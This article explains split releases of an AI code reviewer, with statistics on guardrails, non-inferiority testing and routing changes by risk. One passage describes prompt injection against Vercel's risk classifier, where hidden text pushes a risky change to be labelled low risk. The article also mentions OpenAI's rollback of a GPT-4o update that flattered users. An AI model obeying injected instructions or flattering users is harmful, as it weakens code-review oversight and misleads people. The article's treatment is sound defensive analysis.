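# Split model releases: shipping an update for low-risk changes while a safety-critical segment keeps the old model

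## What a split release is and when the question arises

A split release uses a new version of an AI model for some kinds of cases and keeps the older version for the rest. Developers consider one when an update does what they wanted, such as making the model faster, but also makes it worse on a safety measure for some cases. They can then hold the update, ship it anyway, repair it, or divide the cases between the two versions.

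Suppose a company's AI reviewer reads 100,000 proposed code changes a month and either approves each one or escalates it to a human engineer. Of these changes, 95,000 are routine, covering documentation, tests, formatting and the removal of unused code. The other 5,000 are critical and touch authentication (checking who a user is), payments, infrastructure or safety monitoring. The company proposes to replace its current model, the *incumbent*, with a new one, the *candidate*, which cuts average review time from 10 minutes to 6. Review time is the *optimization metric*, the measure the developers set out to improve.

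The problem is the *miss rate*, the share of seriously defective changes that the reviewer wrongly approves. On routine changes both models miss 4%, but on critical changes the incumbent misses 5% and the candidate 11%. The company treats the miss rate as a *guardrail*, a measure that must not worsen by more than a stated margin, whatever the gain elsewhere. The margin is 2 percentage points in any *segment*, a defined subset of the cases. Here, each segment is a group of *change types*, such as documentation or payments. The candidate passes in the routine segment but fails in the critical one, where the miss rate rises by 6 points.

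Guardrails of this kind come from ordinary product testing. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules the streaming company Spotify uses to decide whether to ship a change. Mainly, at least one success metric must improve and every guardrail must hold. A feature meant to raise the minutes of music played might have podcast minutes as its guardrail. The paper contrasts this with a single combined score, such as a weighted sum, where a large enough gain in one metric can offset a loss in another. Under a combined score, saved minutes could offset missed payment bugs at the code-review company, which a guardrail would not allow. The rule doesn't specify whether to judge the product as a whole or by segment. The candidate fails as a whole but passes for 95% of the changes when judged by segment, and a split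 release relies on the segment-level result.

Meta already uses an AI system, RADAR, to review code changes, merge those it finds to be low-risk and send riskier ones to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) puts its total at more than 535,000 changes reviewed and 331,000 merged, with daily volume reaching 25,000. Meta also faces pressure to review code faster, because changes per developer rose 51% in a year, the amount of code in each human-merged change more than doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

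Updates with mixed results also happen in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a safety report) for that update, reports that the larger model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier ChatGPT model on three sets of difficult prompts. On a test that simulates long conversations about self-harm, its score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI had seen no matching increase in bad responses in trials with real users, and it shipped the update with continued monitoring. A split is practical only when someone can sort the cases before a model handles them. That would have been awkward for this update because a conversation can turn to self-harm at any point, whereas a change to payments code can be identified by the files it touches.

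### Why the average hides the failure

A dashboard that tracked one overall miss rate would show almost nothing wrong with the candidate. Suppose that 2 in every 100 changes, routine or critical, contain a serious defect. A month then looks like this:

| Segment | Changes | Serious defects | Incumbent misses | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 1,900 | 76 (4%) | 76 (4%) |
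| Critical | 5,000 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 11 (11%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 81 (4.05%) | 87 (4.35%) |

The overall rate rises by 0.3 points, within the allowed 2. The candidate would pass a guardrail on the average, even though it misses more than twice as many serious defects as the old model in the code that handles logins and money.

The 2% is an assumption, and critical code may well have more defects than that. The overall rise equals 6 points multiplied by the critical segment's share of all serious defects, so the average would breach the margin only if that share exceeded one third. For that to happen, critical changes would have to be nearly ten times as defect-prone as routine ones.

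The same averaging problem occurs when engineers update large services. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the service's overall error rate is 1%, which may be indistinguishable from ordinary noise. Google's remedy is to report errors separately for each version, which works when a version performs badly in every segment. In the code-review example, however, the candidate's own average is 4.35%, which looks harmless, so the company has to break the figures down by version and segment together.

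Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, when three separate changes degraded its coding agent, Claude Code. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the combined effect as looking like "broad, inconsistent degradation", which the company at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

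### Staged release and scoped release

Developers can give a candidate model part of the work in two ways. A *staged release* reaches a growing share of traffic or users over time, and normally ends with everyone. A *scoped release* covers only certain kinds of case, however long it lasts. A split release is a type of scoped release. The cases that go to the candidate form the *released segment*, and those that stay with the incumbent model or with human reviewers form the *held-back segment*.

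A split release can run on a feature flag, a switch that selects between two versions of some behaviour while a program runs, without a change to the code. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a team that turns a new algorithm on for a random 1% of users and compares them with the other 99%. A flag can also turn a feature on for a chosen group, such as staff or paying customers. Hodgson expects a flag that covers unfinished work to be removed within a week or two, while one that grants features to particular users may stay for years. The flag behind a split release resembles the long-lived kind, except that it selects by type of change instead of by user, and somebody has to maintain it for as long as it is in use.

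The random 1% is a *canary*, a trial of the new version on a small share of live traffic. Google defines the practice as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, followed by an evaluation. If the canary does badly, the operators return its traffic to the old version, which is called a *rollback*.

In the example, a canary gives the critical changes very little protection. Suppose the company sends a random 5% of all changes to the candidate. Of those 5,000 changes a month, about 4,750 would be routine and 250 critical. About five of the 250 would have a serious defect, of which the incumbent would miss 0.25 on average and the candidate 0.55. The canary would have to run for more than three months to produce one extra missed defect, and even then nobody could distinguish it from chance. The canary's small size limits the harm during the trial, but the candidate still receives critical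 changes from the first day, and when the trial ends without an alarm, it receives all 5,000 critical changes a month.

Release tools can make this worse, because some count the absence of a detected problem as a reason to ship. The feature-flag company GrowthBook offers a monitored release that steps through 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% of traffic and rolls back automatically if a guardrail metric gets significantly worse. It advises shipping if the results are still inconclusive at the end, but recommends a regular experiment for features that worry a team more. That advice is sensible for a website button, but results for a rare segment with five relevant cases a month are almost certain to be inconclusive.

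Standard staged rollouts also tend to remove the old model, which a split release needs. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes how Amazon's cloud service for machine-learning models can move traffic to a new model in two or more steps. If no alarm goes off during a "baking period", the service shuts down the machines running the old model. A company that wants to keep the old model for critical changes has to prevent that shutdown.

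Rollback can be slow, and it doesn't undo what the candidate has already done, which is the harder problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that fully rolling back a GPT-4o update took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. A code-review model could probably be switched back faster. But according to arc42's *Canary deployment*, although traffic returns to the old version at once, restoring correctness depends on what the new version wrote to shared data in the meantime. A reviewer's approvals are writes of this kind. If the candidate approved a faulty payments change on Monday, switching models on Tuesday leaves that change in the codebase, and perhaps in front of customers.

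The company can easily combine staging and scoping. It first sets a rule that no critical change goes to the candidate at any stage, then releases the candidate in stages within the routine segment. A first step of 1% would give the candidate 950 routine changes a month, and a step of 50% would give it 47,500. The company can still learn how the candidate handles critical changes through what Google calls traffic teeing, in which both models receive a copy of the same change. The company records the candidate's verdict but acts only on the incumbent's.

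Vercel, a web-hosting company, did something close to a split release in one of its largest code repositories. An AI classifier labels every pull request (a proposed change awaiting a merge) as low or high risk. Documentation, tests and refactoring count as low risk, while authentication and payments count as high risk. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes three phases. At first, the classifier labelled changes without affecting anything. Then engineers could see the labels and dispute them. In the last phase, an AI agent started approving low-risk changes by itself, while high-risk ones still needed a person. Vercel therefore expanded the AI's authority in stages, rather than its share of the traffic. The company decided in advance to end the experiment if engineers had to revert more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual rate), if deployment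 rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. None of 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review was reverted. This is encouraging for the low-risk segment, but engineers only revert a change after somebody notices a defect.

Vercel splits the work between an AI and people, while Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, splits it between models. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a cheaper model coordinates the review of very small changes, and a stronger one coordinates the review of larger ones. Any file that looks security-related gets the full review regardless of size.

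### The four options

The code-review company has four options. The figures below assume that the candidate saves four minutes on every change, routine or critical, and that the split sorts every change correctly.

| Option | Review time saved per month | Serious defects missed in critical code per month |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | none | 5 |
| Ship everything under a waiver | 400,000 minutes | 11 |
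| Split | 380,000 minutes | 5 |
| Repair first | none until the repair succeeds | 5 until then, at most 7 afterwards |

Holding back the update for all changes causes about 6,700 hours of waiting a month, 95% of it for changes on which the new model is no worse than the old one. Holding it back requires building nothing new and adds no risk, but the old model continues to miss five critical defects a month.

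A waiver is a recorded decision to accept a breach of the guardrail, made by someone with the authority to do so. It keeps the whole time saving but allows six more serious defects a month in critical code, or 72 a year. Their harm depends on where they occur, since one might misprint a receipt and another might let a stranger into customers' accounts. Cloudflare has a small-scale version, in which a human reviewer can write "break glass" to force an approval whatever the AI found, and the system records the override. Each override covers one change, typically an urgent fix, whereas the company's waiver would cover 5,000 changes every month.

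Splitting keeps 95% of the saving, with an average review time of 6.2 minutes instead of 6, but the company has to run and maintain two models and sort every change before review. The sorting will be imperfect, so some critical changes will reach the candidate. Their share of all critical changes is the *leakage*. At 10% leakage, the candidate would review 500 critical changes a month, and the company could expect 0.6 more missed defects than if it had held the update.

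Repairing first means that nobody uses the candidate until its miss rate on critical changes is back within the margin, at 7% or below. Each month of repair loses the same 400,000 minutes as holding and also takes engineers' time. The company cannot know in advance how many months the repair will take, partly because the cause can be hard to find. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the flattery. The company would also have to measure the repaired model again on both routine and critical changes, because retraining may change its performance on both.

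## Showing that the guardrail failure is confined to one segment

To justify a split, the code-review company has to show that the candidate breaches the guardrail on critical changes and stays within it on routine ones. Safety on routine changes is harder to show. A breach produces extra missed defects that the company can count, but if a test finds no extra misses, the candidate may be safe or the test may have been too small to find them.

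### Why "no significant regression" is not enough

Many teams approve an update when a test finds no significant regression, meaning that the *confidence interval* for the difference between the old and new models includes zero. This interval is the range of true differences that fit the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true difference in 95% of tests.

Suppose the company tests both models on only 100 defective critical changes, one month's worth in the example. The incumbent misses 5 and the candidate misses 11. The 95% interval for the rise in the miss rate runs from about −1.5 to 13.5 points. It includes zero, so the company would report no significant regression in the segment where the guardrail fails. A similar result for routine changes therefore wouldn't show that the guardrail holds there.

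*Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that most experimentation platforms still apply this rule to changes that are meant to leave the product's metrics unchanged, such as code migrations. The paper objects that the rule is most lenient when data are scarce, because a small test gives a wide interval that nearly always includes zero. With plentiful data, the rule becomes too strict. If the company could test 100,000 defective routine changes, a rise in the miss rate from 4% to 4.3% would count as a significant regression, although it is well within the 2-point margin. Both objections apply to GrowthBook's monitored releases, since any statistically significant harm fails the release, however small, and an inconclusive result means "ship".

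According to InfoQ (2025), Spotify counts a neutral result as informative only if the experiment was strong enough to detect an effect.

### The non-inferiority test

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The company starts by assuming that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least the margin, and it passes the candidate only if the data rule that out. The procedure is short:

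1. Fix the margin before seeing any results. Here it is 2 percentage points.
2. Run both models on changes known to be defective, and subtract the incumbent's miss rate from the candidate's.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the difference. (The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one test to the next.) The sum is the *one-sided 95% upper bound*, roughly the largest rise that is still plausible.
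4. Pass the candidate if the bound is below the margin.

For two miss rates p and q, each measured on n changes, the standard error is the square root of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n. The company's results are as follows:

| Segment | Defective changes tested | Incumbent misses | Candidate misses | Rise in miss rate | Plausible rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,200 | 48 (4%) | 48 (4%) | 0 points | up to 1.3 points | Pass |
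| Critical | 400 | 20 (5%) | 44 (11%) | 6 points | 2.3 to 9.7 points | Fail |

In the routine segment, the standard error is 0.8 points, so the upper bound is 1.3 points, below the 2-point margin. For critical changes, the table gives a two-sided 95% interval, and even its lower end is above 2 points. The data therefore show a breach there, which is a stronger finding than a failure to show safety. The smaller test on 100 critical changes would have been inconclusive because its interval included the margin. Under a non-inferiority test, an inconclusive segment keeps the old model.

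The 1,200 cases are about the minimum for this margin. If the two models are equally good, a test of that size passes the candidate about 80% of the time, a probability called the test's *power*. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so a margin of 1 point would need about 4,750 defective changes for the same power. According to Alcain and colleagues, practitioners often abandon non-inferiority tests because they need such large samples, and go back to checking whether the interval includes zero.

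### Choosing the margin

The non-inferiority test comes from medicine, where a new drug that is easier to take than an old one may only have to be nearly as effective. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), released as a draft for consultation, typically allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, while the company allows 5%. At 2.5%, the routine bound would be 1.6 points, and the candidate would still pass.

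The agency also says that the margin for a safety comparison should be based on an acceptable increase in risk. If no feasible trial could rule out a relevant loss, the sponsor should admit that rather than pick a wider margin that the trial can meet. The sponsor also may not widen the margin because it expects the new drug to be better in some other way. At the code-review company, that rule would stop a manager from arguing for a 4-point margin because reviews will be four minutes faster. The company can weigh the saved time against the measured risk once it has the results.

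The margin is easier to judge as a number of missed defects. At the 2% defect rate assumed earlier, the routine segment has 1,900 serious defects a month, so a 2-point margin permits 38 more misses than the present 76. The test result doesn't rule out a rise of 1.3 points, which would mean about 25 extra misses a month, or about 12 if only 1% of routine changes are defective. Both numbers exceed the six extra misses in critical code that the split is meant to prevent. The best estimate of the rise is zero, and a missed defect in a test file usually does less damage than one in a login page. Still, a company that would be alarmed by 25 more missed defects a month has chosen too wide a margin.

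Small losses can also add up. If five successive updates each raised the miss rate by 1 percentage point, and each passed when compared with its predecessor, the rate would rise from 4% to 9%. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference model as well as the incumbent would expose this drift. Alcain and colleagues describe a related problem, in which teams keep trying variants until one passes its guardrails by luck.

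### Tests that make the models look alike

A badly designed test can pass a dangerous candidate no matter how many cases it has. The European Medicines Agency uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Low sensitivity makes two treatments look more similar than they are, which hurts the sponsor of an ordinary trial, who is trying to show that a drug is better, but helps the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial.

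If three quarters of the critical test cases contained planted errors so obvious that both models always caught them, the true miss rates of 5% and 11% would appear as 1.25% and 2.75%. The measured rise would be 1.5 points, and with enough cases the candidate would pass in the segment where it is dangerous.

Medical researchers can check a trial's sensitivity by including a placebo group, since a trial that can't distinguish an effective drug from a placebo can't compare two drugs either. The company could do the same with a deliberately weak reviewer, such as a small model. If the weak reviewer scores about as well as the incumbent, the cases are too easy. The company could also compare the incumbent's test results with its past record. If it usually misses 4% of routine defects but misses only 1% in the test, the test differs from real work in some way that matters. Neither check helps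 with undiscovered defects, because the test set contains only known ones.

### Running both models on the same changes

The bound of 1.3 points was calculated as if the models had reviewed two separate samples, but both reviewed the same 1,200 routine changes. A *paired* analysis compares the models change by change. It is usually more precise because some defects are harder than others for any reviewer to catch, and that variation cancels out when both models review the same changes. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the models tend to miss the same defects. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they increase statistical power without more data.

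The gain can be large. Suppose that both models miss the same 36 changes, and that each model's other 12 misses are changes the other model catches. Only the 24 changes that just one model misses contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error falls from 0.8 points to 0.4, the upper bound from 1.3 points to 0.7, and the possible extra misses from about 25 a month to 13. The company would need about 4,600 defective changes for each model to get the same precision from separate samples.

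Pairing also shows differences that equal totals can hide. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from two systems that each solve a different subset. The 12 defects that only the candidate missed are therefore worth reading one by one. The pass stands if they are scattered typos in test code, but if eight of them are deleted error checks, the candidate has a new weakness that gains elsewhere offset in the totals.

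All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but code changes often come in batches. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for *clustered* standard errors, which account for groups of related test questions. In an extreme case, the 1,200 changes might come from 100 automated clean-ups that each made the same mistake in 12 files, and a model would catch either all 12 or none. The company would then have 100 independent cases and an unpaired upper bound of about 4.6 points, which is too high for the routine segment to pass.

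### Failures too rare to appear in the test

The standard error formula gives zero when neither model misses anything, even though uncertainty remains. This matters for rare, severe harms, such as a routine-looking clean-up that deletes customer data.

The *rule of three* covers this case. If a harm has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. The reasoning is that if the true rate were p, the chance of seeing n clean cases would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their patients. Applied to the company's 95,000 routine changes a month, it gives these sample sizes:

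| Rate of harmful approvals to rule out | Clean cases needed | Harmful approvals a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 1 |

To rule out one such approval a month, someone would have to check more than three months of routine changes and find none. By the same rule, Vercel's true revert rate for low-risk changes could still be about 0.45%, or 1 in 220, even though it had no reverts among 671 of them. That is well below the company's usual rate of about 1.7%, but the result provides little evidence about a disaster that happens once in 10,000 changes.

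Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 harmless answers in a row to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for that but far too small for rarer harms. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to give 520 harmless answers as one that fails half as often, so that result barely distinguishes them.

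Better test cases can do more than a bigger sample. In Kaur's illustration, a testing method provokes harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One clean run then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are invented, but the principle applies to code review. The company could write destructive changes that look like harmless clean-ups, keep those that the weak reviewer usually approves and a good reviewer usually catches, and test the candidate on them. Testing it on ordinary changes with no destructive defect would provide almost no evidence about this danger.

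### Segments chosen after seeing the results

So far the boundary between routine and critical changes has been fixed from the start. In practice, a team may start looking for a boundary only after a candidate has failed overall and it hopes to save part of the update. It then sorts the results by change type, sets aside the types that look bad and proposes to release the rest.

Searching many change types for guardrail failures can find failures that don't exist. If the company tests 20 change types in which the candidate is harmless, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company would then hold back the update for a safe change type, which wastes some time.

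The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the candidate raises the miss rate from 5% to 8% in all 20 change types, and the company has 80 defective changes of each type. A test of all 1,600 together would almost certainly detect the rise. A test of a single type has only about a 19% chance, so on average about four types would show a significant regression. The team would conclude that the failure was confined to those four and release the candidate for the other 16, where it is just as bad.

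Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, recounts a well-known warning about subgroups from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly worked, with 804 deaths from vascular causes in the first month among patients who took it and 1,016 among those who did not. To show how unreliable subgroup results are, the investigators divided the patients by star sign and combined the least promising signs. Aspirin appeared useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths among those who took it and 147 among those who did not. For all other signs, the figures were 654 and 869. Peto notes that people often believe subgroup findings with no better statistical support.

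Regulators have acted on such a finding. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a trial published in 1978 suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. That approval was in effect a split release, with women as the held-back segment. Some subgroup restrictions have stronger support, such as the one for the heart drug prasugrel, discussed later.

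A subgroup result found this way can be false even when it has a convincing explanation. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that showed no overall benefit in a first trial but seemed to help some patients. Researchers then tested each treatment in a second trial limited to that kind of patient. Four of the second trials found no significant benefit, and the fifth was not published. One of the treatments, glyceryl trinitrate, had a plausible mechanism, animal evidence, a promising pilot trial and a significant result in patients treated within six hours. But the first trial had examined 15 subgroups, which gives a 54% chance of at least one false positive. The second trial, with 1,149 patients, did not confirm the benefit.

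Bath and colleagues chose the five cases as examples, not through a systematic survey, and some of the second trials may have been too small. For brain haemorrhage surgery, pooling the relevant patients from both trials gives a borderline benefit. Even so, they knew of no individual stroke trial in which pursuing a subgroup had succeeded.

### What the company should require

The company can reduce the risk of a misleading result by defining the segments and predicting which one will fail before it looks at any results. Peto would take a single planned comparison of this kind somewhat more seriously than others, but warns that planning several can still mislead.

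The company should also test whether the candidate's effect really differs between segments, which statisticians call an *interaction test*. A failure in one segment and a pass in the other don't establish this, because the results might differ only by chance. In the example, the rise in the miss rate is 6 points larger for critical changes than for routine ones, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 10.1 points. If the candidate's effect were the same in both segments, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. That is strong evidence if the company chose the two segments in advance. If it tried 20 ways of dividing the changes and kept the most striking one, the standard *Bonferroni* correction would lower the 5% threshold to 0.25%, and the 0.4% result would not meet it.

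A company that found its boundary by searching therefore needs a fresh test set of changes that weren't used to choose the segments or train the candidate. Critical changes take the longest to collect. At 1,900 routine and 100 critical defects a month, 1,200 routine cases take less than three weeks to accumulate, while 400 critical ones take four months. The company can avoid the wait by setting aside part of its archive before the search begins. After using those cases to confirm one boundary, it can't reuse them to confirm a revised one.

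The last requirement is a causal explanation that makes predictions. Suppose engineers find that the candidate is faster because it reads fewer of the surrounding files. A spelling correction needs no other files, while a login check may depend on five. If this is the cause, giving the candidate the missing files should bring its miss rate on critical changes back down. The candidate should also have trouble with removing unused code, a routine change that is safe only if nothing elsewhere still calls that code. The company should test that change type separately, and may have to move it to the incumbent. Without an explanation, the company cannot guess which untested changes share the weakness, which is a major consideration in deciding whether to split at all.

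### Combining the tests into one decision

In the version that Schultzberg and colleagues set out, Spotify's complete decision rule requires one improved success metric and intact guardrails. It also requires that no metric be significantly worse than before and that the experiment pass quality checks, such as whether users were divided between the versions in the planned proportions. A metric can therefore pass its non-inferiority test and still stop a release. Spotify's *Lesson 1*, a guide for users of its experimentation software, gives an example in which a metric has clearly fallen, but by less than the margin, and concludes that the feature is not safe to launch. Alcain and colleagues object to this strictness, while Schultzberg and colleagues defend it as protection against teams that set their margins too wide.

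Because an update must pass every guardrail, adding more gives a bad update no extra chance of approval, and Schultzberg and colleagues leave the 5% error rate of each guardrail test unchanged. But each added guardrail gives a good update another chance to fail. With ten independent guardrails, each tested at 80% power, a harmless update passes all of them less than 11% of the time. With four, it passes all of them only 41% of the time, and *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) reports a median of four guardrails in Spotify's latest 1,296 experiments. A larger sample fixes this by raising the power of each test. In simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the corrections proposed by Schultzberg and colleagues raised the share of good updates that shipped from 26% to 86%.

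A split release changes this reasoning because the company releases the candidate in any segment that passes, even if others fail. Each extra segment is therefore another chance to approve something harmful. If the candidate is worse by the full margin in 20 independently tested change types, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake, the chance of at least one wrongful release is again 64%. The company therefore has to tighten the tests as it adds segments. With two segments, it can allow each a 2.5% error rate. The bound for the routine segment is then 1.6 points, the same as under the European drug guideline, and the segment still passes.

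Some newer rules allow more verdicts than pass or fail. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run experiments on recommendation software and decide whether to keep, extend or discard each change. Each business area is responsible mainly for its own guardrails, and a breach generally sends the change to a human reviewer. Extending a weak test is better than shipping the change by default. However, the system's guardrails use composite metrics, which have the same weakness as a single combined score.

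Alcain and colleagues propose measuring *expected loss*, the probability that an update does harm multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. They would block a release if this value is high and send it to review if it is middling. Noisier tests give a higher expected loss. If both models miss 4% of routine defects, the expected loss is about 0.3 points with 1,200 cases and 1.1 points with 100. For the small test on critical changes, where the interval included zero, it is about 6 points.

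At Meta, thresholds set on this measure reproduced an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, of which 14 were launched and three blocked. When each experiment was tested against thresholds set on the others, the method matched all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks. The committee's decisions were the only standard of correctness, so the trial shows agreement with the experts but not whether they or the method prevented harm. An average is also the wrong measure for the rarest and worst failures, because a tiny chance of deleting customer data barely changes it. For those failures, the company still needs the rule of three.

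## Telling low-risk changes from safety-critical ones

Once the company has shown that the candidate is safe for routine changes but not for critical ones, it must sort each new change before either model reviews it. It can sort by what the change does, by who or what wrote it and how that author's earlier changes turned out, by which system it touches, or by a statistical model's estimate of the chance of harm.

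Any information used to classify a change has to exist before the review starts. A change shouldn't switch segments while it waits for review. The classification should also be hard for submitters to manipulate, because anyone in a hurry would prefer the faster reviewer.

| Basis | Known before the review? | Stable? | Can the submitter choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes, once a person or model has read the change | Until the author revises the change | Partly, through wording or by splitting the change |
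| Source and track record | Yes | Until the record changes | Sometimes, by submitting through another source |
| System touched | Yes, from the file paths | Yes, while the list of systems is up to date | Hardly, for a direct edit |
| Predicted risk | Yes, if the model uses only early information | Shifts with revisions and retraining | Partly, by reworking or splitting the change |

The company also has to sort its test cases with the same rule it will use on live changes. The candidate passed its test on 1,200 defective changes classed as routine. If engineers sorted those by hand and a classifier sorts the live ones, the released segment will contain kinds of change that the test left out, and the 1.3-point bound on the extra miss rate won't apply to them.

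### Sorting by content

Vercel's risk classifier is a language model that reads the title, description and code of each change. Its high-risk category covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Its low-risk category includes visual changes and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the code, then explain its reasoning, then give the label, so that it bases the label on the code rather than the title. Each assessment costs about five cents.

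The classifier labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This default is a weak point because some dangerous changes show no sign of danger. Deleting a function call, for example, looks like tidying up unless the reader knows that the call was the only check on a user's permissions. Vercel also tuned the classifier to err toward false alarms, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review while a miss lets risky code through. That tuning helps when the code contains some hint of risk, but a change with no hint is still labeled low risk. A more cautious company could add a third label, "unclear", and send those changes to the old model. Vercel already does something similar by sending a change to a person when the classifier crashes or returns an invalid answer.

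According to Vercel, the classifier flags 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. The remaining 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes are labeled low risk. Some of these probably still reach a human reviewer, because two fixed rules override the classifier. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected paths always need a person's approval.

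The submitter writes everything the classifier reads and could hide instructions to it in invisible characters or code comments, an attack called *prompt injection*. Vercel strips out invisible characters, tests the classifier against three kinds of injection every time it deploys a new version, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It concedes that no single defence is certain to work, citing research in which attackers defeated 12 published defences at success rates of 71 to 100%. The classifier can only output one of two labels, so a successful attack can't make it run code. Vercel says that at worst one low-risk change would be approved automatically, but an attacker would have more reason to disguise a high-risk change as a low-risk one.

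Even an honest submitter might write a title that mentions a change's 40 lines of documentation but not its one line of login code. The company's rule should therefore classify a change by its riskiest part. It also needs to cover changes split into pieces, since a 120-file change could be submitted as two 60-file changes, neither of which would trigger Vercel's size rule.

### Sorting by the system touched

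A simple program can check file paths as soon as somebody submits a change. The path shows that an edit is to a payments file no matter how the submitter describes it.

Amazon reportedly drew a boundary of this kind in March 2026, after outages on its retail website. The outages lost about 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5, according to NDTV, which cited a Business Insider report on internal documents. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. To add what the senior vice-president in charge called "controlled friction", Amazon required engineers changing these systems to have two people review the work, record it in a documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks based on the company's reliability rules.

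Some press accounts suggested a boundary based on a change's source, with stricter rules for changes made with AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal Amazon briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and other factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that, according to the Financial Times, the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting the briefing was prepared for.

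Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or its cloud business, AWS. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, a spokesperson similarly said it was inaccurate that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

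The correction does not mention the 335 systems, so both accounts can be true if Amazon tightened the rules for its most important systems regardless of who or what wrote the code. Amazon's version of events is also a reason to base the rules on how critical a system is. If an engineer made the faulty change after reading bad advice, a rule for AI-written code would not have covered it, but a rule for critical systems would have, as long as the affected system was on the list.

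Path rules ignore what a change does. They hold back a spelling correction in a payments file but release a change to shared code elsewhere that the payments system depends on. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such rules had worked at Meta, where an expert for each area of the codebase listed the paths they considered most important. Applied to past changes, the lists would have stopped 27.3% of all changes and 38% of those that caused serious outages. Stopping the same share at random would have caught about 27.3% of the harmful changes, so the lists did only somewhat better than chance.

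### Sorting by predicted risk

Statistical models did much better than the experts' lists in the same comparison. Mockus and colleagues tested a model of file risk that relied mainly on whether a file had been involved in an earlier outage, whether it belonged to core services, and how long it was. When it stopped the same share of changes as the lists, it caught 56% of the outage-causing ones. A model that also used features of the change, such as how many files it modified, caught 60.8%.

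This work led to Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a proposed change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a serious incident. Meta developed it to relax *code freezes*, periods such as holidays when a company blocks changes to avoid outages. At first, Meta's release engineers decided what could go out. When the company outgrew that arrangement, it switched to the experts' path lists, and later to logistic regression, a standard method of turning several measurements into a probability. The regression used about a dozen measurements chosen from almost 100, including the author's experience and whether the code served a highly critical system.

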